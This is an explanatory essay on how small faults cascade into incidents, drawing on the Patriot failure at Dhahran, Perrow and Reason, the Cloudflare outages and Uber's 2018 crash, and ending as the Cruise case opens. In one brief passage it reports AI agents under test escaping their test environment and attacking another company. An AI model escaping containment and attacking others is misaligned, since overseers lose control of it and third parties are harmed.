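# How small errors in AI systems become major incidents

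## What counts as a small error, and why some errors spread

Several serious failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems began with ordinary mistakes, such as a missing filter in a database query, a wrong label for an object in the road, or a login token with too many permissions. Researchers studied how such small mistakes grow into disasters in nuclear plants, aircraft and hospitals long before anyone studied the question in AI, and most of the vocabulary for describing the process comes from their work.

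A small or trivial error, as the term is used here, is common, local and easy to fix. Competent people make such errors every week. Each one is in a single place, such as one line of code or one setting, and whoever finds it can usually fix it within hours. The definition leaves out the size of the harm because that depends mostly on what surrounds the error. In a 1991 case that did not involve AI, the gap between the size of the error and the size of the harm is easy to measure.

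### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Army had stationed batteries of Patriot missiles in the area to shoot down such weapons, but none fired. The fullest explanation is in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress.

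A Patriot radar that detects a possible Scud has to find it again a moment later to confirm what it is. The battery's computer therefore predicts where the missile will be next and marks out a region of sky, the "range gate", and it discards whatever the radar detects outside that region. The prediction needs the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form. Its digits run on for ever, and the computer's registers, which held 24 bits, cut them off. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a University of Minnesota web page, gives the loss as about 0.000000095 of a second for each tenth that the clock counted. In 100 hours the clock counts 3,600,000 tenths:

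0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO worked out how far the range gate drifted from the target as the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the gate had moved so far that the system could no longer track a Scud. Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours.

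That calculation is incomplete, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by the same proportion, the errors cancel almost perfectly. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* explains why they did not cancel. Programmers had adapted the 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one of their changes was a more accurate routine for converting the clock time. The program needed that routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time for one pulse from an accurate time for another, so the difference contained the whole accumulated error. The rounding would have done no harm if the programmers had kept the old conversion everywhere.

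Several people had a chance to prevent the Patriot failure at Dhahran. Israeli users sent data on 11 February that revealed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The Patriot Project Office in Alabama released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users against "very long" run times but gave no number, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. GAO reports that the corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape was in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, a day before the attack, but had not yet been loaded into Alpha Battery's computer. Skeel adds that other people seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at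 all, so even with a correct clock the battery might have fired and missed.

The case illustrates the terms that accident researchers use. A *fault* is a defect or mistake in one part of a system, which may or may not cause harm. At Dhahran it was the missing calls to the new routine. A *latent condition* is a weakness already in the system that does no harm until a trigger meets it. The fault was a latent condition when the Patriot ran for only a few hours at one site, as its designers had expected. A *trigger* is the event that starts an incident at a particular moment, here the arrival of a Scud. In a *cascade*, a failure in one part causes failures in others. The wrong time misplaced the gate, so the system lost the target and the battery did not fire.

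*Tight coupling* means that parts of a system are connected with so little slack that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can act. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound leaves very little slack. A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, as the accurate and inaccurate conversions did. The *blast radius* of a fault is how much of a system, or how many people, it can affect. Every battery with that version of the software carried the fault, so the blast radius was large, but the fault mattered only where a battery had been running for a long time when a Scud came in.

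### Normal accidents and lined-up gaps

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the ideas of coupling and complexity in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia article, restates the argument. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so every part will fail at some time. Designers know this and add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or training course anticipated, and the combination defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before the operators can understand them. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have such an accident even if everyone does their job well. Perrow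 called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they happen often.

Charles Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators would have handled any one of them easily. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators did what their training told them to do, which made things worse, and over half of the core melted.

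Perrow's theory applies to systems that are both tightly coupled and full of unexpected interactions. A dam is tightly coupled, but a failure in it is easy to understand. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a teacher is absent, somebody finds a substitute. Perrow thought extra effort would not be enough only in systems with both properties, and for those he recommended redesigning the technology or giving it up.

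People often apply the theory more widely than Perrow did. He held that the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. He wrote that accidents caused by the failure of a single component are vastly more frequent than system accidents. He also thought that catastrophe takes bad luck. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the potential of Bhopal, where thousands died, but the other conditions for a catastrophe did not coincide in any of them. One of his complaints about accident investigators applies to any collection of AI incidents. They blame the conditions they find after an accident without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Missing filters and excessive access rights are conditions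 of this kind, and most never lead to a post-mortem, the written account that a company makes after an incident.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, but harm comes when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create through decisions that may have been sensible, and which can lie dormant for years. Reason concluded that nobody can predict the exact slip, but people can find and repair latent conditions before anything happens.

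Perrow is more pessimistic, because nobody will have planned a repair for an interaction that nobody foresaw. He also relayed the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that backups can do more harm than good. Some authors dismiss Reason's model as an oversimplification, as Cohen, Shappell and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the 'Swiss Cheese Model' and Its Application to Patient Safety*, but Cohen and colleagues think its underlying theory is often misunderstood.

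Dhahran fits Reason's model better than Perrow's. The slices are the warning message, the reboot and the corrected tape. *Machine Failing*, an article on accidents with military software, rejects the label "normal" for Dhahran because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. It attributes the accident to the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it, since neither group knew what the other assumed about how long the system would run. That seems right for the two weeks before the attack. But the fault itself, an improvement in one place that broke an unnoticed balance elsewhere, is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

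### What learned components add

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, pointed out that people turn to machine learning in exactly the cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as logic. There is therefore no full specification to check the component against. A programmer can look at the Patriot code and see that a call is missing, but no line in a trained model corresponds to a wrong answer in that way.

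Wrong answers also look like right ones. Conventional software often stops with an error message when it receives broken input, whereas an image classifier returns a label and a chatbot returns fluent text whether or not the content is correct. This can cause a *silent failure*, which produces normal-looking output and raises no alarm. Older designs had some protection against this. Machine translation, for instance, used to run in separate steps with a sanity check at each. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that a single model trained end to end has no such checkpoints.

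Sculley and colleagues called another difficulty "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs all its inputs together, so a shift in one can alter how it uses the rest. If one input has always been slightly miscalibrated, the model will have adapted to the error during training, and an engineer who quietly corrects the input will make the model worse. The half-finished Patriot improvement did damage in much the same way. In their second example, a company keeps its old product numbers alongside the new ones, and a year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers while a model still relies on them. Other teams may also feed a model's predictions into their own systems without telling its owners, which creates tight coupling that nobody has documented.

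Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have their own quirks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in phrasing or spelling can sharply alter a model's performance, and that random sampling can produce different outputs under identical conditions. As a result, an engineer who tries to reproduce a reported failure may not see it. Errors can also spread widely because a company can serve millions of people from one model, so a change to that model, or to the instructions and filters around it, can reach all of them on the same day.

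### Does Perrow's theory describe AI?

Bianchi and colleagues judged the AI systems of 2022 to be highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products passed the output of one model to another, and they expected that to change before long. They added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties, since almost anyone can obtain a model while few can build a reactor, and since developers release models that work only up to some level of accuracy. They advised keeping the coupling loose, for example with a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation before the system carries it out.

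The essay is short and its evidence is thin. It cites Chernobyl as the kind of accident Perrow described, but Perrow denied that it was. In one of its AI examples, children ordered toys through a voice assistant without their parents' knowledge, which involves coupling to a credit card but hardly any mysterious interaction. Its forecast about coupling has held up much better. By 2025 and 2026 researchers were writing about teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "cascading reliability failures", in which one agent's wrong output becomes another's valid input and the consequences often widen at each step. The 2025 paper on risk analysis holds that an agent typically builds on a dubious result, where a human colleague might question it. That generalisation is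 about models that developers have since replaced, and how far it holds needs to be measured.

Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's label to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Unlike Perrow, it argues that society may choose to accept an occasional accident rather than redesign the system, and may learn from it, as computer specialists did after a runaway program disabled some 6,000 machines in 1988. But it uses "normal" to mean little more than "bound to happen", and it does not identify the small failures that interacted. Identifying them would make the label informative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment must describe the relevant interactions.

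Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in organisations. Their paper, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, borrows its main idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers saw damage to the shuttle's seals on flight after flight, but each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, until those who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same drift in AI companies, which treat each release that passes without disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. They present this explanation as a complement to Perrow's, but it suggests a different remedy. If people had learned to live with the warnings before an accident, somebody could have acted on them, so the accident was not inevitable in Perrow's sense. They chose their three historical disasters because investigators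 had documented them thoroughly, and they concede that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

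## Cloudflare, November 2025: an oversized file for a bot-detection model

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, where they keep copies of pages near readers, absorb attacks and filter out unwanted automated traffic. The company estimates that roughly 20 percent of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025). On 18 November 2025, most of the traffic through its network failed for about three hours. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the services affected, according to *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business.

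In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Matthew Prince (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions. He published the whole chain of events the same day, including the faulty query, so it is easier to follow how the small failures interacted than in most AI incidents.

### From a permission to a crash

Cloudflare's Bot Management product includes a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person. Website owners write rules that use the score, for instance to block bots. A "feature file" lists the model's inputs, which are traits of a request called features. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network because bot operators keep changing their tactics.

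A query to ClickHouse, a database system that spreads large tables over many machines, produced the file. Users query a table in a database named `default`, and ClickHouse collects the data from underlying tables in a second database, `r0`. Users already had implicit access to `r0`, but when they listed a table's columns they saw only the ones in `default`. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers made the access to `r0` explicit. This was part of a change to run each query under the account of the user who started it, so that one user's bad query could not slow down everybody else's.

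The query behind the feature file fetched the names and types of all columns in a table called `http_requests_features`, without specifying a database. This made no difference while users could see only one database. After the permissions change at 11:05, the query also returned the columns from `r0`, so the file contained duplicates. In the vocabulary of accident research, the missing filter was the fault, a latent condition until then, and the permissions change was the trigger. As with the Patriot software, somebody improved one part of a system while another part still depended on the old behaviour.

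The file then went to the core proxy, the program that handles each request passing through Cloudflare's network. To save time, the proxy reserves memory for the model's features in advance, with a limit of 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the bad file had more than 200. In the newest version of the proxy, the code that read the file returned an error. The code that called it used `unwrap`, a command that stops the program on any error, so the proxy crashed and visitors got error pages with codes in the 500s, which indicate a server failure.

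The numbers in this step do not add up. Prince writes in one place that the file doubled in size and in another that the query more than doubled the rows, but a count of 60 features has to grow more than 3.3 times to pass the limit of 200. He does not explain the gap, and ThousandEyes repeats both figures without comment. Perhaps the file listed more features than the model used, or the query returned several copies of each column, but these are guesses. The main account still holds, since traffic recovered once Cloudflare put back an older file, but we don't know how far below the limit the file was before the change.

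### Why diagnosis took hours

An automated test noticed the problem within minutes, and most of the lost time went on finding the cause.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the failing proxy |
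| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop producing new files and test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

These times come from Prince's timeline, although his text gives the start as 11:20. A later company document gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, which matches neither the timeline nor the text.

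The network repeatedly failed and recovered because the engineers were applying the permissions change to the database machines gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change, and every five minutes a new file, good or bad, went out to the entire network. ThousandEyes describe a service that could work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45. Internal errors seldom repair themselves, so the engineers suspected an attack. Once every database machine had the change, the network stayed down. Gradual release normally protects a system, but here it made the failure harder to diagnose, because Cloudflare introduced the permissions in stages but sent the file that depended on them to the whole network at once.

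Then Cloudflare's status page, where customers look for news of outages, also went down. Another company hosts the page, and it does not depend on Cloudflare's network. Prince calls its failure a coincidence, but on the day some of the team took it as a sign that somebody was attacking both. This was plausible because a group of hijacked machines called Aisuru had recently been flooding networks with traffic. The first visible symptom also misled the team. It appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use, and engineers spent part of the first 90 minutes limiting accounts and redirecting traffic there. In Perrow's account of Three Mile Island, correct readings similarly misled the operators.

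### A loud failure and a silent one

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy, FL, to a new one, FL2. Both received the bad file. FL2 crashed and returned errors. FL kept running but could not compute proper bot scores and gave every request a score of zero.

The crash in FL2 harmed everyone whose traffic needed the bot module, and Cloudflare knew about it within minutes. FL failed silently, because it kept handling requests without returning errors. Customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors, while customers who didn't use the bot scores noticed nothing. If every customer had still been on FL, Cloudflare's graphs of server errors might have stayed flat, and it might have learned of the fault from complaints.

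The silent failure did less damage to customers than the loud one. At 13:05, before they were sure of the cause, engineers switched Workers KV and Access, a login service, to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but failed silently, and error rates fell. Cloudflare's email filter also degraded quietly during the outage. It lost a source of information about senders' addresses and became less accurate at spotting spam, though Prince reports no critical harm to customers from this.

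The model contributed to the 18 November outage because it needed fresh inputs on every machine every few minutes, which created the tight coupling. The model itself did not malfunction. Nothing in its training was wrong, and no programmer had to work out why it gave particular answers. An ordinary data file with the same error, sent out once a month after a trial on a few machines, would probably have failed only on those machines.

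### Logins and retries

Much of the remaining harm came from Cloudflare's dependence on its own products. Companies use Access to check people's identity before letting them into internal applications. Access relied on the proxy, so new logins failed for most users from the start of the outage until 13:05, though people who had already logged in could keep working. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the puzzles that tell people from bots, did not load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its own dashboard, where customers change their settings, so customers who were not already logged in could not get in.

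Some customers bypassed Cloudflare another way, by changing their sites' address records so that visitors went straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first switch around 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the fault, and X switched around 13:40. X then lost the copies of its content that Cloudflare kept near users, and the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Distant users could reach X, but it was slow for them.

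The recovery caused a smaller outage. Once the old file was in place, a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries of earlier failed attempts hit the dashboard. Many customers again had trouble reaching it from 14:40 to 15:30, until Cloudflare added capacity. Engineers finished restarting the last services at 17:06. Cloudflare's debugging tools had also made the main outage worse. They attach extra information to every unexpected error, and with so many errors they used enough computing power to slow down the requests that still worked.

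### The outage of 5 December

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare's network failed again, this time for 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28 percent of its web traffic. Engineers were responding to a serious security hole in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To inspect more of each incoming request, they began gradually raising a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so they switched it off using a system that sends a setting to every server within seconds.

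According to Cloudflare (2025), the emergency switch disabled a rule of a type that nobody had ever disabled this way before. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it looked for the rule's results and found none. The error had been in the code for many years. FL2 was unaffected this time, so the November incident is not evidence that the old proxy was safer. The switch went out at 08:47, and engineers had reversed it everywhere by 09:12. Diagnosis was easier than in November because a single change had gone everywhere at once and the errors followed immediately.

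*Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)*, an article in the independent newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, criticizes Cloudflare for once more releasing a seemingly harmless change to the whole world at once. Cloudflare had already promised to stop doing this, but admitted that the work was unfinished.

### "Code Orange: Fail Small"

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from 19 December, traces both outages to the lack of a staged rollout for configuration, the settings and data files that software reads while it runs. In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a change to a small share of machines or users first and stops if it does harm. Cloudflare released software this way, trying it on its employees' traffic, then on growing shares of customers, starting with those who pay nothing. A monitoring system could withdraw the release automatically.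 Configuration changes instead went through a system called Quicksilver, which carried each one to 90 percent of the servers within seconds. Customers like that speed when they are blocking an attacker, but Cloudflare concluded that its own staff rarely need it.

The largest part of the fix is a tool named Snapstone, which packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the network's health and reverses the change if something goes wrong. Teams could do this before, but each had to build its own tools, and few did so consistently. A Snapstone package can hold a data file like the one in November or a single switch like the one in December.

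A staged rollout depends on monitoring the right thing. A monitor that counted error pages would have stopped the November file at once on the new proxy. The old proxy produced no error pages, so the file might have passed every stage there while customers' rules blocked real visitors. Each Cloudflare team defines the measurements that show whether its release has worked, so protection against silent failures depends on how well the team chooses them.

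Two other repairs concern how a machine handles a bad file that still reaches it. Under the new rules, a proxy that cannot read a new feature file keeps using the *last known good* version, the most recent one known to work. The bot model then runs on slightly outdated inputs, and hardly anyone notices. At 14:24 on the day of the outage, engineers manually returned to an older file, which the proxy should have done automatically three hours earlier.

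If no old version is available, the designers have to choose whether a component *fails open*, letting traffic through unchecked, or *fails closed*, blocking it. Cloudflare chose to make the bot model fail open, because a few hours of unfiltered bots do less harm than a website nobody can reach. A login check should fail closed. When Access broke in November, nobody whose login failed got through to the application behind it, which is what companies that use it would want. Failing open is harder to notice because the site keeps working after the check has stopped, and an attacker may be the first to find out. Logging these errors helps if somebody reads the logs, and Cloudflare promised in its December report that its systems would do so.

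Cloudflare's engineers found two places where a sensible default would have spared most customers in November. One was the code that read the file. The other was the connection between the proxy and the Bot Management module. When the module crashed, the proxy could have let requests through with a passing score.

To limit the damage from errors that still get through, Cloudflare began running separate copies of a service for separate groups of customers. Its Workers system, which runs customers' own programs, now has several independent parts. One serves only free customers and gets new versions first, as a test. In one week of spring 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 Workers releases this way, often with several in progress at once.

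In both outages, security systems and circular dependencies kept staff from the tools they needed, and only a handful of people had emergency access. Cloudflare has since built backup ways into 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using them. It also wrote a set of rules called the Codex, which AI code reviewers apply to every change. One rule bans `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts.

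When Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete, it claimed that the work "would have avoided" both global outages. That is the company's judgement of its own repairs. In the same announcement, it made the narrower and more believable claim that the November change would now damage only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

### Has anything tested the claim?

A third outage came on 20 February 2026, while the repairs were under way. Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that belonged to customers, and the services at those addresses became unreachable. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the faulty change was part of those repairs. Staff had been removing customers' address blocks by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote a task to automate the work. The task requested a list of blocks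 awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter's name without a value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, which the task began deleting. As in November, a query returned more than its programmer intended and the next program accepted the result.

The new task had been in the code since 5 February. Testers had checked the steps a customer would follow, but not the case in which the task changed customers' data on its own. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. Because it worked through the list one step at a time, it had removed only 25 percent of the customer-owned blocks by then. Restoring them took until 23:03, partly because the programme's promised quick return to a last known good state was not yet in use. Cloudflare puts the whole incident at six hours and seven minutes, an hour longer than its own timeline shows.

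In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) was struck that work meant to make the network safer had helped to break it. He also regards the timing as unavoidable, because a risk remains until the fix is ready, even when engineers know about it and are working hard on it. His point also applies to the December outage.

Cloudflare finished the programme in the spring of 2026, and there is no sign of a global failure like the two in 2025 from May to late November. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reviews the year's major outages, including Microsoft's on 12 November, and names only the February incident for Cloudflare. On 13 August, Cloudflare's own list of post-mortems had nothing newer than the announcement that the programme was complete, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the February incident.

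Cloudflare has continued to have smaller faults. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026), which collects notices from the company's status page, counts between 78 and 101 incidents of all severities each month from April to October. Those from 28 October to 4 November were all limited to a region or to particular products. On 20 November the dashboard and API returned errors in the European Union, but outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues in EU region* (2026) reports no effect on the delivery of stored pages. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reports that six days later a small group of customers could not get into the dashboard, but the network that serves visitors kept working.

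Counts of complaints are poor evidence of whether the repairs worked. On 3 September users reported a wave of problems, but Cloudflare said its services were operating normally, according to International Business Times Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026). On 27 October many sites loaded slowly or not at all. La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet* reported that Cloudflare blamed firmware updates in other vendors' firewalls. If that is right, the fault is not evidence for or against the repairs.

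About seven quiet months are consistent with Cloudflare's claim, but an unchanged network could also have had them. By Prince's account, the company went more than six years before November 2025 without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, even though it was sending configuration worldwide in seconds. Better evidence would be a bad file that reached a few machines and spread no further, but Cloudflare's public post-mortems have not yet described one.

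## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: two self-driving car accidents

Cloudflare's bot model worked as intended, and the damage came from the data and settings around it. In these two accidents, a self-driving car's software misjudged a person in the car's path. Each company had also written a cautious rule for emergencies, which made the harm worse. Uber's cars briefly held off hard braking, and Cruise's cars moved out of the lane after some collisions.

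### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

Shortly before 10 p.m., an Uber self-driving test car, a converted Volvo XC90, struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an Uber employee, the "operator", in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

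The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used their data to label each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown, and then predicted where the object would go. Each label except "other" could come with a typical goal. For example, the software expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. It also based its predictions on the object's *tracking history*, the places where the sensors had already detected it, which shows its direction and speed.

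Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. It predicted that objects labelled "other" would stay where they were. Uber had not designed it to account for jaywalkers, so it did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It might still have predicted from Herzberg's movement that she was crossing, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

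| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
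| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and kept detecting her until the crash. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until its last prediction. When her label changed, the software predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted for a fraction of a second, it used that very short history and the goal of a vehicle or cyclist to predict that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle again, this time on a collision course, and the car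 could no longer steer around her.

The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, so this was a silent failure until the last second.

#### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, since a test car that brakes violently for nothing is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in a system still under development.

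At 43 mph a car travels about 63 feet in one second. After the one-second delay, Uber's software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the collision less severe, Uber had designed the software to sound an alarm and slow the car gently instead. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The limit on how fast braking could build up also mattered, though the delay gets most of the attention. At 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if braking had begun at once, the car would have slowed by only about 8 mph in that time. The Volvo could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it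 from 43 mph in about 70 feet. That was roughly the distance left when the software recognised the emergency, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Uber's car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

#### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

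Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 of the 20 runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to Volvo's specification, the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, so the car was at the edge of the system's range. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided better evidence by driving the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting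 it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

Uber later solved both technical problems. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both tried to brake at once. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, the Volvo systems stayed on.

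#### The person in the driver's seat

Uber had turned off the car's factory automatic braking and restricted its own system's braking, so it was relying on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, where operators noted unusual events, but the tablet's data show no activity at the time.

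The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber had made that distraction more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Then Uber installed the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Nobody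 seems to have checked this operator's videos before the crash, although she had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times.

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites studies of it in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. A rule that delays braking for a second so that a human can step in relies on the human already watching the road.

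Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks, though its software did not account for this. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they regularly met such pedestrians. Their training included motorised dummies that behaved like jaywalkers. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to question why it trained its staff for jaywalkers but not its software. In Reason's model these gaps are latent conditions, and each could have been fixed before March 2018.

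After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changes and account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast and allowed the car to brake hard to soften a collision it could not prevent. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was testing at no more than 25 mph. It then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own, because Uber had changed several things and the new version got the label right. Keeping the history is still a more robust repair than better labelling, since it works even when the label is wrong.

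### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, had been running a driverless ride service in San Francisco since 2021. The accident of 2 October 2023 was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. Cruise (2024) published the main account, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise and General Motors were Quinn Emanuel's clients, and Cruise hired Exponent.

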